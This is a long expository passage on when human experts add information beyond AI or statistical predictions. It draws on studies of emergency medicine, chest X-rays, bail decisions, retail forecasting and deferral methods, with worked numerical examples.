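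An out-of-distribution detector is software that can flag unfamiliar inputs. The simplest kind flags any input on which the model's confidence is low, so it misses unfamiliar inputs when the model's confidence stays high. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, a detector set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Their special training cut that to 12%, but the rate for the photographs of other everyday things stayed at 71%. *Trust Issues* (2020) was also negative about using uncertainty estimates to detect unfamiliar patients in medical records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision-making models, still lists as an open question which signals other than low confidence would reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

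Even a perfect detector of strange records would miss the outbreak, because each patient looks like patients the AI has seen before. To notice it, someone has to look at many patients together. Suppose the AI answers "ill" for 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. When 5% of patients are ill, it answers "ill" for about 4.5% of all patients. When half are ill, it answers "ill" for 35.5%. A hospital can use this rise to estimate the new base rate before any diagnoses are confirmed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies such methods, and cautions that many classifiers are overconfident and need calibrating first.

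A changed link can produce the same rise. If only 5% of patients are ill but a harmless new virus causes the AI to answer "ill" for a third of healthy patients, the AI again answers "ill" for about 35.5% of all patients. The two situations need opposite corrections, because the AI's estimates are too low in an outbreak and too high with the harmless virus. Checking the diagnosis of ten patients the AI calls ill would usually be enough to tell the two apart, since nearly all such patients are ill in the outbreak and only one in ten is with the harmless virus.

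### Can people do better?

People misjudge new situations too. Michael and colleagues note that people, like language models, are most overconfident on hard questions, and doctors had trouble adjusting to the new troponin tests. The clinician's own 60% may be out of date. If she learned to judge patients when 5% were ill and hasn't allowed for the outbreak, her 60% should now be 97%.

Her advantage is that she can know conditions have changed before she can judge well under the new ones. The Michigan nurses didn't need to diagnose sepsis better than the model to see that it was raising too many alerts. Such knowledge justifies distrusting the AI's stated confidence, but it doesn't by itself make her own answer right. In the outbreak, she can also use the new base rate to work out which way to correct the AI and by how much. With a changed link, she may know only that the AI's 90% is no longer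 accurate, which is a better reason to order another test than to replace "healthy" with "ill".

Once enough local outcomes are available, a hospital can use them to recalibrate the model. This works well when the base rate has changed, because the same correction applies to everyone. It helps less when the model is poor at distinguishing patients who will develop the condition from those who won't. Rescaling the original sepsis model's scores would have brought its probabilities closer to the observed rates, but its AUROC would have stayed at 0.63 because rescaling doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients.

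Some methods recalibrate continuously. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that adjusts its list of possible answers after each case. The adjustments limit how often the AI drops a correct answer the person already had and how often it fails to supply one the person missed. This guarantee holds however the cases change, but it covers average error rates over time, not any particular patient. It also requires someone to supply the true answer after every case. In the first week of an outbreak, a clinic may have very few true answers to give the AI, while the clinician may already have heard about the outbreak.

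She also needs to know when the hospital has updated the AI. Once someone has entered the new base rate, the AI will give this patient 68% by itself. If she then corrected for the outbreak again, she would get 98%.

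## How can one find the cases where human judgment adds information?

A clinician often can't tell whether the AI's number already reflects what she has noticed, but a hospital can look for the answer in past cases. If doctors can tell apart patients whose records are identical, they must know something the records leave out. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a statistical test that works even if nobody knows what the doctors noticed.

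### Swapping the doctors' decisions

Suppose two patients have identical records. A doctor admits the first and sends the second home, and only the first turns out to need hospital treatment. If someone swapped the two decisions on paper, both would be wrong. One such pair proves little, because a doctor who tossed a coin would sometimes get it right too. But if doctors know nothing beyond the record, then over many pairs a swap should remove errors about as often as it adds them. The test has four steps:

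1. Pair up patients whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap the two decisions if it lands heads, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors were probably using something outside the record.

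The earlier example of the bedside sign would give a positive result. The AI had identical records for 1,000 patients, and the clinician answered "ill" for the 100 who showed the sign, 60 of whom were ill. If the 1,000 patients are paired at random, swapping the clinician's answers within a pair changes the number of errors only when the two patients received different answers and had different outcomes. On average, swapping would add errors in about 52 of the 500 pairs and remove them in about 2. If she had picked her 100 patients at random, swapping would add errors in about 8 pairs and remove them in about 8.

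Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors there can use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that combines nine items, including blood pressure, two blood tests and whether the patient has fainted. The study counted patients as needing admission if they required an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. A specialist usually decided on the procedure, which reduces the risk that a patient had it only because the emergency doctor had admitted them.

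| Who decides | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The swaps suggest that the doctors' judgment adds information, although on accuracy alone the doctors look replaceable. Swapping would have added errors in 66 of the 1,808 pairs, removed them in 4, and made no difference in the rest. In the 265 pairs that didn't match exactly, the doctors might have been responding to a difference in the record. But the 1,000 closest pairs all matched exactly on the nine items, and among these, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2.

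The doctors could have known, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the patient's electronic record may not list them.

The result applies only to models that use those nine items. A model that could read the rest of the record might find the blood thinners there. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians add anything to a specific AI can match patients on the AI's output instead of the record. In the running case, it would pair patients who got the same 10% from the AI and swap the clinicians' answers. Either way, the test gives one result for all the patients together, so it can show that doctors know something extra but not which patients they know it about.

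### Cases that no model can tell apart

Exact matches become rare as records grow richer, and no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replaced identical cases with indistinguishable ones. They start from a class of models, which might be eight existing algorithms or every decision tree below a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable for that class if, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a weak relationship with the outcome. In symbols, for every model *f* in the class,

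|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group.

X is the record and Y is the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when there is no such tendency, and α is a small tolerance. The patients in a group may look different, as long as no model in the class can use the differences to predict who is ill.

With a short list of models, one can form such a group by collecting the cases to which every model gives the same prediction. No model's prediction varies within the group, so none can be related to the outcome there. With an unlimited class of models, software builds one predictor and corrects it wherever a model in the class can reduce its error, until no useful correction is left. The cases that share a prediction then form a group. This is a form of multicalibration in which the class of models replaces the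 levels of human confidence.

Next, the software fits a straight line to the past cases in each group, predicting the outcome from the human's judgment. For a new patient, it finds the right group and uses that group's line to turn the clinician's judgment into a prediction. If her judgment has been useless for that group in the past, the line is flat and the prediction is the group's average outcome.

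Alur and colleagues prove that, within each group,

squared error with the human's judgment ≤ squared error of any model in the class − 4 Cov(Y, judgment)² + 2α.

The proof has three steps. First, a model's squared error is the variance of the outcome, plus the variance of the model's predictions, plus the square of any difference between their averages, minus twice the covariance of the predictions and the outcome. Since that covariance is at most α, no model can beat the group average by more than 2α. Second, a line fitted to the human's judgment beats the average by the squared covariance of judgment and outcome, divided by the variance of the judgment. Third, the judgment is a number between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most a quarter, and the line therefore beats the average by at least 4 times the squared covariance.

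In the bedside example, the records are identical, so α is zero. The best a model can do is predict 10% for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.09. The clinician's answer and the illness occur together in 6% of patients, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so the covariance is 0.05 and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.01. The actual improvement is 0.028. The guarantee is lower because it must also hold for a clinician who answers "ill" for half the patients, whereas she does so for only a tenth.

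### Eight algorithms and 148 X-rays

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from the leaderboard of a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Eight radiologists had also read the images. The researchers used the majority vote of five radiologists as the ground truth and compared the other three with the algorithms. Across all 500 images, neither the radiologists nor the algorithms were clearly better.

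On 148 of the images, however, all eight algorithms answered "collapsed lung". The paper gives each radiologist's rates of correct answers on these images, and all six rates fit a split of 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. The counts below are based on that split.

| | Answered "no collapse" | Right when they did | Right answers in all 148 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 (51%) | 107 |
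| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 (41%) | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 107 |
| Each algorithm | 0 | | 106 |

All three radiologists added information, but that alone does not justify letting a radiologist overrule the algorithms. Only 28% of the patients in the group had no collapse, but among those for whom a radiologist disagreed with the algorithms, the share was between 41% and 53%, depending on the radiologist. Letting the radiologists overrule the algorithms would have produced one more correct answer with the first radiologist, nine fewer with the second and one more with the third.

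The second radiologist's opinion is still worth having. When this radiologist answered "no collapse", the chance of a collapsed lung fell from 72% to 59%, and when the answer was "collapse", it rose to 78%. "Collapsed lung" remains the better answer either way, but using these probabilities instead of a flat 72% lowers the squared error from 0.203 to 0.196. The method of Alur and colleagues would use the opinion in this way, to adjust the estimate by a learned amount.

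The paper's own comparison is more favorable to the radiologists. They did better than every algorithm in this group on the measure it uses, the correlation between answers and outcomes. On that measure, anyone who gives the same answer for all 148 patients scores zero, however many of the answers are right. The sample is also small enough that the first radiologist's true rate of being correct when disagreeing, observed as 18 out of 35, could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

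The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray and hadn't examined the patient, so they added a different reading of the same image. Private information can therefore be in data that the model already has, and a better model might extract it. The eight algorithms are several years old, and if a newer one could separate some of the 148 patients, the group would no longer be indistinguishable.

Another weakness is that the truth labels came from other radiologists, so a radiologist was "right" when most of five colleagues agreed. A habit that radiologists share and the algorithms lack would count as information, even if it had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. An algorithm that detected a real collapse would have been marked wrong if most of the five had missed it.

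### Better predictions without better decisions

Eight algorithms is a small set, and a richer class of models might leave people with nothing to add. Alur and colleagues tested this with a task in which people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape room and guessed whether each group had escaped. The richer class was every regression tree up to five questions deep. A regression tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The predictor built from this class was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of four sets of human participants. Even so, people's guesses were related to the outcome within every group of photographs that the trees couldn't separate. The trees used 33 features, such as the number of people and their ages, while the participants saw the whole photograph.

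Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the method to the emergency department. Sorting 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine items in the risk score produced 669 sets of identical records, most with only a handful of patients, far too few to learn where the doctors' judgment helps. The researchers instead looked for groups whose members couldn't be separated by decision trees up to three questions deep, and found that seven groups were enough.

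Doctors' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these larger groups. But when the researchers used those decisions to improve predictions for 724 new patients, the squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors may know something about a minority of patients that barely affects the average error.

With only seven groups, a hospital can consider a separate policy for each. It could admit everyone in a group, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. One combination left just one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. With it, the hospital would admit 54% of the patients who didn't need admission, compared with 77% when doctors made every decision. But it would also admit fewer of the patients who did need it, 97.4% compared with 99.7%. Clinical guidelines set a minimum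 of 99% for any automated rule. Alur and colleagues compared the combinations and reported their results on the same 724 patients, so the ones that looked best would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

### Putting a value on a judgment

A hospital may also want to know how much a clinician's judgment is worth once it has the AI's. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, define this as

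R(AI's prediction and human's judgment) − R(AI's prediction alone).

R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is for every combination of inputs. The payoff can be anything the hospital cares about, such as the share of correct answers. In the bedside example, the clinician's judgment raised that share from 90% to 92%, so the judgment is worth 2 percentage points.

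That average doesn't show which cases the value comes from. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second measure, which calculates the value of a particular signal in the cases where it occurs. For the 100 patients the clinician calls ill, her answer raises the number of correct decisions from 40 to 60, so it is worth 20 points per patient. For the 900 she calls healthy, it is worth nothing, because the decision would have been the same without her. A hospital with these figures would know to take her judgment into account when she answers "ill".

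The value also depends on the payoff. If all mistakes are equally bad, the second radiologist's opinion has no value for the 148 X-rays, because the best answer is always "collapsed lung". Suppose instead that a false alarm is twice as bad as a missed collapse, so that a false alarm counts for two penalty points and a missed collapse for one. Always answering "collapsed lung" gives 42 false alarms, or 84 points. Following the second radiologist gives 22 false alarms and 29 missed collapses, or 73 points, so the opinion is now worth following even though the radiologist is no more accurate. Guo and colleagues offer a way to check whether one source of information is more valuable than another under every payoff that rewards honest probabilities, which is useful when people can't agree on the payoff.

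They also compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. The outcome was the results of two blood tests, one of them for troponin, which is a more independent standard than a vote among radiologists. For every model, the model and the reports each added information that the other lacked. Radiologists can therefore add information even when other radiologists don't decide the correct answer.

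The same measure can be used to calculate how much an AI's prediction adds to a human's judgment. In an online experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One AI used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised to stop people interpreting them, so it could add more to their judgment. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other AI. When the display also highlighted which features gave the AI information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Because the researchers built this difference in information into the task, the experiment shows that the measure can identify the more helpful of two AIs under favourable conditions, but not that large differences are common.

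All these values are upper limits, because real people and hospitals rarely combine information perfectly. An analyst must also estimate the values with a model trained on past cases. If the model fits noise in the data, worthless judgments will appear to have value, so the analyst has to test the model on cases it wasn't trained on.

### Choosing which cases to send to a person

Another line of research builds the choice into the AI. In learning to defer, a system learns both to answer and to decide when to pass a case to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to work from the 1950s on classifiers that could decline to answer. Modern versions also take into account how good the expert is. During training, the system is penalised for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on the cases it passes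 on. The best possible rule is to defer when

P(expert is right | record) ≥ P(AI's answer is right | record).

This resembles the confidence-gap rule, but it uses the expert's track record on similar cases instead of her stated confidence. If the AI is 90% confident that a patient is healthy, the system consults the clinician only if she is right about at least 90% of patients with records like this one. In the bedside example she is right about 920 of the 1,000, so the system would pass all of them to her, including the 100 with the sign, about whom she is only 60% confident.

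On the 148 X-rays, the same rule would never consult the second radiologist, who was right about 97 patients while the algorithms were right about 106. It would lose the information in the radiologist's answers, because it can only hand over the whole decision, not adjust an estimate from 72% to 59%.

Most of these systems also assume that the expert's ability stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, and in simulations it outperformed systems that ignored the time. In practice it can learn only from cases it has already passed to the expert and for which someone has supplied the true answer.

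People's time is limited, so it also matters which parts of a case they look at. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a human could then be asked about a few of them. To choose which, the researchers first remove the part of the human's rating that the AI's ratings already predict. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about an aspect is

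β² × Var(remaining human rating),

where β measures how strongly the remaining part predicts the paper's final score. An aspect is worth a human's time if people's ratings vary in ways that the AI can't predict and the variation matters to the outcome.

This formula doesn't include the size of the disagreement between human and AI. An AI that rates every paper two points too high will disagree widely with human reviewers, but software can correct its ratings by subtracting two. When Tan and colleagues chose two aspects by the largest expected disagreement instead of by the formula, the error in the predicted score was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. For comparison, a full human review had an error of just under half a point. Similarly, a clinician who always puts the chance of illness 50 percentage points above the AI's estimate will often disagree with it, but her estimate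 adds no information to the AI's.

Asking about just three aspects of a paper (the evidence for its claims, its originality and its significance) came within 0.013 points of the full review's accuracy. This result probably overstates the accuracy of using three aspects, because the researchers used a language model to extract the human ratings from the same reviews whose scores they predicted. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten gave.

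These methods learn from a completed set of past cases. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) instead proposes an algorithm that learns from human checks as they come in and moves later checks to the tasks that need them most. The algorithm is for an organisation that has many kinds of task, a fixed budget for human checking and no prior knowledge of how reliable the AI is on each kind.

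### What the past cases must contain

In the running case, a hospital needs standalone judgments, AI outputs and true outcomes to use any of these methods, just as it does to estimate the joint distribution. Past decisions can hide some of the true outcomes. It also helps to record the clinician's judgment before she sees the AI's prediction, because Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when they see a confident one. Judgments made afterwards may therefore understate what she could have found out alone.

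The hospital needs records of many patients. In the bleeding study, only 70 of the 1,808 pairs provided any information about the doctors' knowledge. Among the 100 best-matched pairs alone, swapping would have added errors in 5 and removed them in 1, a difference that could have been luck.

The population must also be stable, as it must for calibration, and Alur and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work.

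Even a large, stable set of records can miss a "broken leg", a rare fact that should change the decision. In the study of conference papers, 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed ethics, so the human ratings of ethics hardly varied and the formula never selected it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such factors, regardless of the formula's result, and that they also review a random sample of cases in full. In a hospital, a random sample would let clinicians see what they notice in patients whom the AI would otherwise have cleared without them.

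## Do human overrides improve decisions in practice?

A clinician who sometimes knows something the AI doesn't can still make a hospital's decisions worse if she also often overrides it when she knows nothing extra. So the methods that detect human knowledge in past cases don't establish whether people's actual overrides do more good than harm. Psychologists were already arguing about that when the predictions came from formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

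### The case against overriding

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl set out the best-known case against overriding in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). One of their main examples is the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their answers to a long personality questionnaire. The rule adds a patient's scores on three scales, subtracts the scores on two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. It was right for 70% of 861 patients. Goldberg gave the same test results to 29 judges, and the best of them was right 67% of the time.

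A study by Leli and Filskov, which Dawes and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing overrides than a comparison of people with a rule does, because some of the clinicians saw the rule's answer before giving their own. The task was to detect progressive brain damage from intelligence tests. The rule was right in 83% of new cases. Without it, inexperienced clinicians were right 63% of the time and experienced ones 58%. When they could see the rule's answer, accuracy rose to 68% for inexperienced clinicians and 75% for experienced ones. Either group could have reached 83% by copying the rule every time.

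Dawes and colleagues concluded that people who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. In some of the studies they reviewed, people did no better than the rule even when they had interviews or other information that it didn't use. They accepted that a fact such as a broken leg should overturn a formula's prediction, and suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode less often, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

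Two later reviews support the general pattern. In William Grove's review of 136 comparisons, described earlier, people were rarely better than formulas. Where formulas were better, the margin was often much more than five percentage points. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, which Recht also cites, statistical methods did better in 52%, people did better in 10%, and the rest were about level.

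### Did the scoring decide the result?

Recht's explanation, outlined earlier, is that the terms of these contests nearly guarantee that the formula wins. His proof sorts people into groups with identical records. Let *n* be the number of people with a given record, *N* the total number of people, and *q* the share of the group who turn out to be ill. If everyone with that record must receive the same prediction *p*, and S(*p*, outcome) is the score for predicting *p*, then

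average score = sum over all records of (*n*/*N*) × [*q* S(*p*, ill) + (1 − *q*) S(*p*, healthy)].

The best *p* for each record depends only on *q* and the scoring method. Finding *q* means counting past cases, which is what a statistical rule does. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

When decisions are scored by the number of correct answers, nobody who has only the patients' records can beat a rule that uses the right counts. In the bedside example, 1,000 patients have identical records and 100 of them are ill. The best policy is to call them all healthy, which is right 900 times. A clinician who has only the record, and calls 100 patients ill because something about them seems odd, will be right about 820 times.

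This is a strong objection to using the reviews as evidence against every kind of override. The best reason to override is that the human has information the AI lacks, and comparing the two on the same data leaves that information out.

But the argument doesn't explain everything that Dawes and colleagues reported. It shows that the best possible rule for a set of data can't do worse than the experts, and nobody had shown that Goldberg's rule, a sum of five scores, was the best possible one. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess used an even cruder method to predict which prisoners would break parole. He counted how many of 21 favourable factors each man had. Recht reports that for men classed as unlikely to offend, Burgess's method was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. For men classed as likely to offend, it was right 51% of the time, compared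 with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method made a prediction for every man. Logic alone doesn't guarantee that simple counting will do this well, and it did so here because the experts used their information poorly.

The proof also doesn't apply to people who had more information than the rule. It assumes that two patients with the same record get the same answer, but a clinician who can see the bedside sign may answer differently for each. In the example, she is right 920 times out of 1,000, and her average score fully reflects this. The proof excludes private information because it fixes the data, not because it scores by averages. When people with extra information still do worse than the rule, this is an empirical finding about people rather than a consequence of the proof.

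Recht also objects to averages because a doctor or a judge may consider benefits to the individual that no score includes. That is a reason to question the score. It doesn't support a clinician who overrides the AI because, she says, the patient is probably ill, since that claim can be checked against what happened to such patients. Meehl made the same reply in 1954 to clinicians who said "This one is different", asking how often they had been right when they said so.

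### Car parts and sales forecasts

A company can answer Meehl's question by ignoring some of its managers' overrides at random. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha persuaded an American car-parts retailer to do this for *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. The retailer's software recommended removing parts that weren't earning their shelf space, and its merchants rejected more than half of these recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, randomly selected stores followed the software while other stores followed the merchants' decisions.

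The overall loss of 5.77% described earlier includes a gain of more than 23% on products new to the market. Most car parts are mature or declining products, so losses on those outweighed the gain.

Suppliers were a good source of information for merchants about new parts. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets it repaired at a dealership, so a retailer sells few of the parts and has little data on them. The dealers buy from manufacturers that also supply the retailer, and merchants told the researchers that they often talked to these manufacturers. A merchant could therefore learn that dealers were ordering a lot of a part before the retailer's software had any sales to analyse.

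A newer experiment had a better overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm, but left the rest to the algorithm. They found that the merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

The web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues explains when such changes make a forecast more accurate. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120. The ideal change is +20, but any increase below 40 reduces the error, because an increase of 40 would leave the forecast as far above the truth as it was below. A change helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice as big as it should be. Over many forecasts, where ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's change,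 the condition (leaving aside any constant bias) becomes

Cov(ε, η) < −½ Var(η).

A useful change goes in the opposite direction to the forecast's error, so the covariance between changes and errors has to be negative. It has to be negative enough to outweigh the random variation that people add when they adjust forecasts, so a merchant with real private information can still make forecasts worse. In the experiment, the variance of the changes was 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181. It was −2,065, and the changes made the forecasts clearly more accurate.

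New products again benefited most. The merchants cut the average squared error of their forecasts by about 60%, while the average for established products hardly changed. But only 521 of the 17,476 products were new, and most of the added profit came from established ones. The tenth of products with the highest margins accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. For products between the 10th and 40th percentiles of margin, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. They adjusted low-margin products almost as often as high-margin ones, so the company could have kept the whole gain with much less work by asking them to review only the products that earned the most.

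It isn't clear why overriding lost money in one experiment and made money in the other. One possibility is that merchants in the first had to accept or reject a finished recommendation, while merchants in the second contributed what they knew about demand and let the software calculate the consequences. The first experiment was also limited to parts the software had flagged as poor sellers, where a merchant's optimism was more likely to be wrong.

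The evidence from sales forecasting is larger in scale but less controlled. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff adjusted the output of forecasting software. Actual sales figures later showed whether the original or the adjusted forecast was closer. Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies.

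Large adjustments to forecasts helped more than small ones, which often did harm. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that forecasters need a good reason to risk a large change in front of senior managers, whereas many small changes were just tweaks. At the food manufacturer, staff adjusted 91% of forecasts.

The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments should have been downward. Together, all the adjustments there reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been over 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that larger reduction from the same data in which the pattern was found, so another company shouldn't expect a gain of that size.

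At the fourth company, a retailer, forecasters' upward adjustments increased the average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin had scored the adjusted numbers as predictions of sales, but the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. Nobody could say whether the numbers were good for that purpose either, because the forecasters had never decided how small the risk of running out should be.

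### Outcomes that nobody sees

The retailers could see what happened under both the software's decision and the merchant's. Hospitals and courts often see the outcome of only one decision, which distorts any count of good and bad overrides. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

In the running case, suppose the clinician overrides the AI for all 40 patients whose chance of having the illness she puts at 60% and the AI puts at 10%. She gives them all antibiotics, and they all recover. Without a test to confirm the illness, the hospital can't tell whether 26 of them were ill or only 8. A record that counts every recovery as a success would make all 40 overrides look right, and so make overriding look better than it is. If she had deferred to the AI and sent the patients home, the ill ones would probably have come back, and the hospital would have learned of its mistakes.

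The bias can also go the other way. American judges often see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The court finds out whether either happens only if the judge releases the defendant, so when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and detains the defendant, nobody learns what that person would have done.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 3,000 low-risk defendants, and the court assigns them at random to three judges, 1,000 each.

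| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 12% |
| C | 90% | 14% |

The three judges released 2,400 people, of whom 292 (12%) missed court or were arrested. The stricter judges had lower rates, which suggests that the people they detained were riskier than average. The algorithm would have released everyone, so its rate would probably have been higher than 12%. The fair estimate is 16%, which comes from extending the trend in the table to a judge who releases 100%. Using 12% would unfairly favor the algorithm over the judges, and the better the judges were at picking out risky defendants, the larger this error would be.

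*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) uses this kind of extrapolation to study bail decisions in a large city on the American east coast. Without it, according to a 2023 version of the paper, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. That range covers every possibility from none of the detained defendants misbehaving if released to all of them misbehaving.

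The method needs cases to reach judges more or less at random, as they did in this city, where judges worked rotating shifts. It also needs some judges who release nearly everyone, so that the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data. Few hospitals assign patients to doctors in a way that meets both conditions.

### Ninety per cent of judges

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system that used facts such as age and past arrests. It recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges released more than half of those defendants and detained 12% of the ones it recommended releasing.

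A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she thinks the city should detain fewer people. Only the first kind of override tests her predictions. Angelova and colleagues separate the two by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compare her with an algorithm that releases the 83% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the scores but wanted a higher release rate would release the same defendants as this algorithm, and so would do exactly as well.

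The judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the weaker judges don't seem to have been focusing on preventing some kinds of misconduct at the expense of others.

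The successful judges were hard to identify. They were similar to the others in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often, for similar-looking defendants. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The successful judges stood out for their use of information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each group's release decisions from only the facts the original algorithm used. The successful judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, so the other information they used was helpful. The remaining judges did worse than the model's predictions of theirs, and would have improved if they had applied their own habits more mechanically. In a survey about setting bail, the successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental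 health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more easily swayed by a recent shocking case.

Most of this information was easy to record. The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, from a printed report that listed the defendant's charges and address and sometimes included a warning from a court officer. The hearing lasted less than five minutes. A more capable model could read the same report, so the study doesn't show whether the successful judges could improve on a current model.

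Making judges more cautious about overriding may not help much. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow a recommendation to detain, but misconduct rates barely changed.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The bail study infers the value of private information from judges' decisions. In an experiment, researchers can instead give people the information and observe how they use it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and lab results, and whether they saw an AI's estimates.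 The AI, a 2019 image model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, and without one, cancer becomes more likely.

Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the correct answer on average. Seeing the AI's estimates moved theirs about 18% closer to the AI's but brought no significant improvement in accuracy, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

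The 4% may slightly overstate how much the history helped. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and patients get follow-up tests mainly when a radiologist suspects something, so the researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the correct answer. This avoids the selective-labels problem because the specialists judged every patient. But the specialists had also read the histories, so radiologists who saw the history were compared with people who had seen it too. This also put the AI at a disadvantage.

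Seeing the AI's estimate had an average effect close to zero because it helped in some cases and did harm in others. It helped when the estimate was near 0, meaning the AI was confident the condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. It did harm when the estimate was in the middle of the range, and when the radiologist had been confident the condition was absent. The running case, with a confident AI and an unsure clinician, resembles the cases where it helped.

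Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the evidence with a version of the log-odds formula:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × AI's evidence + *d* × radiologist's own log-odds.

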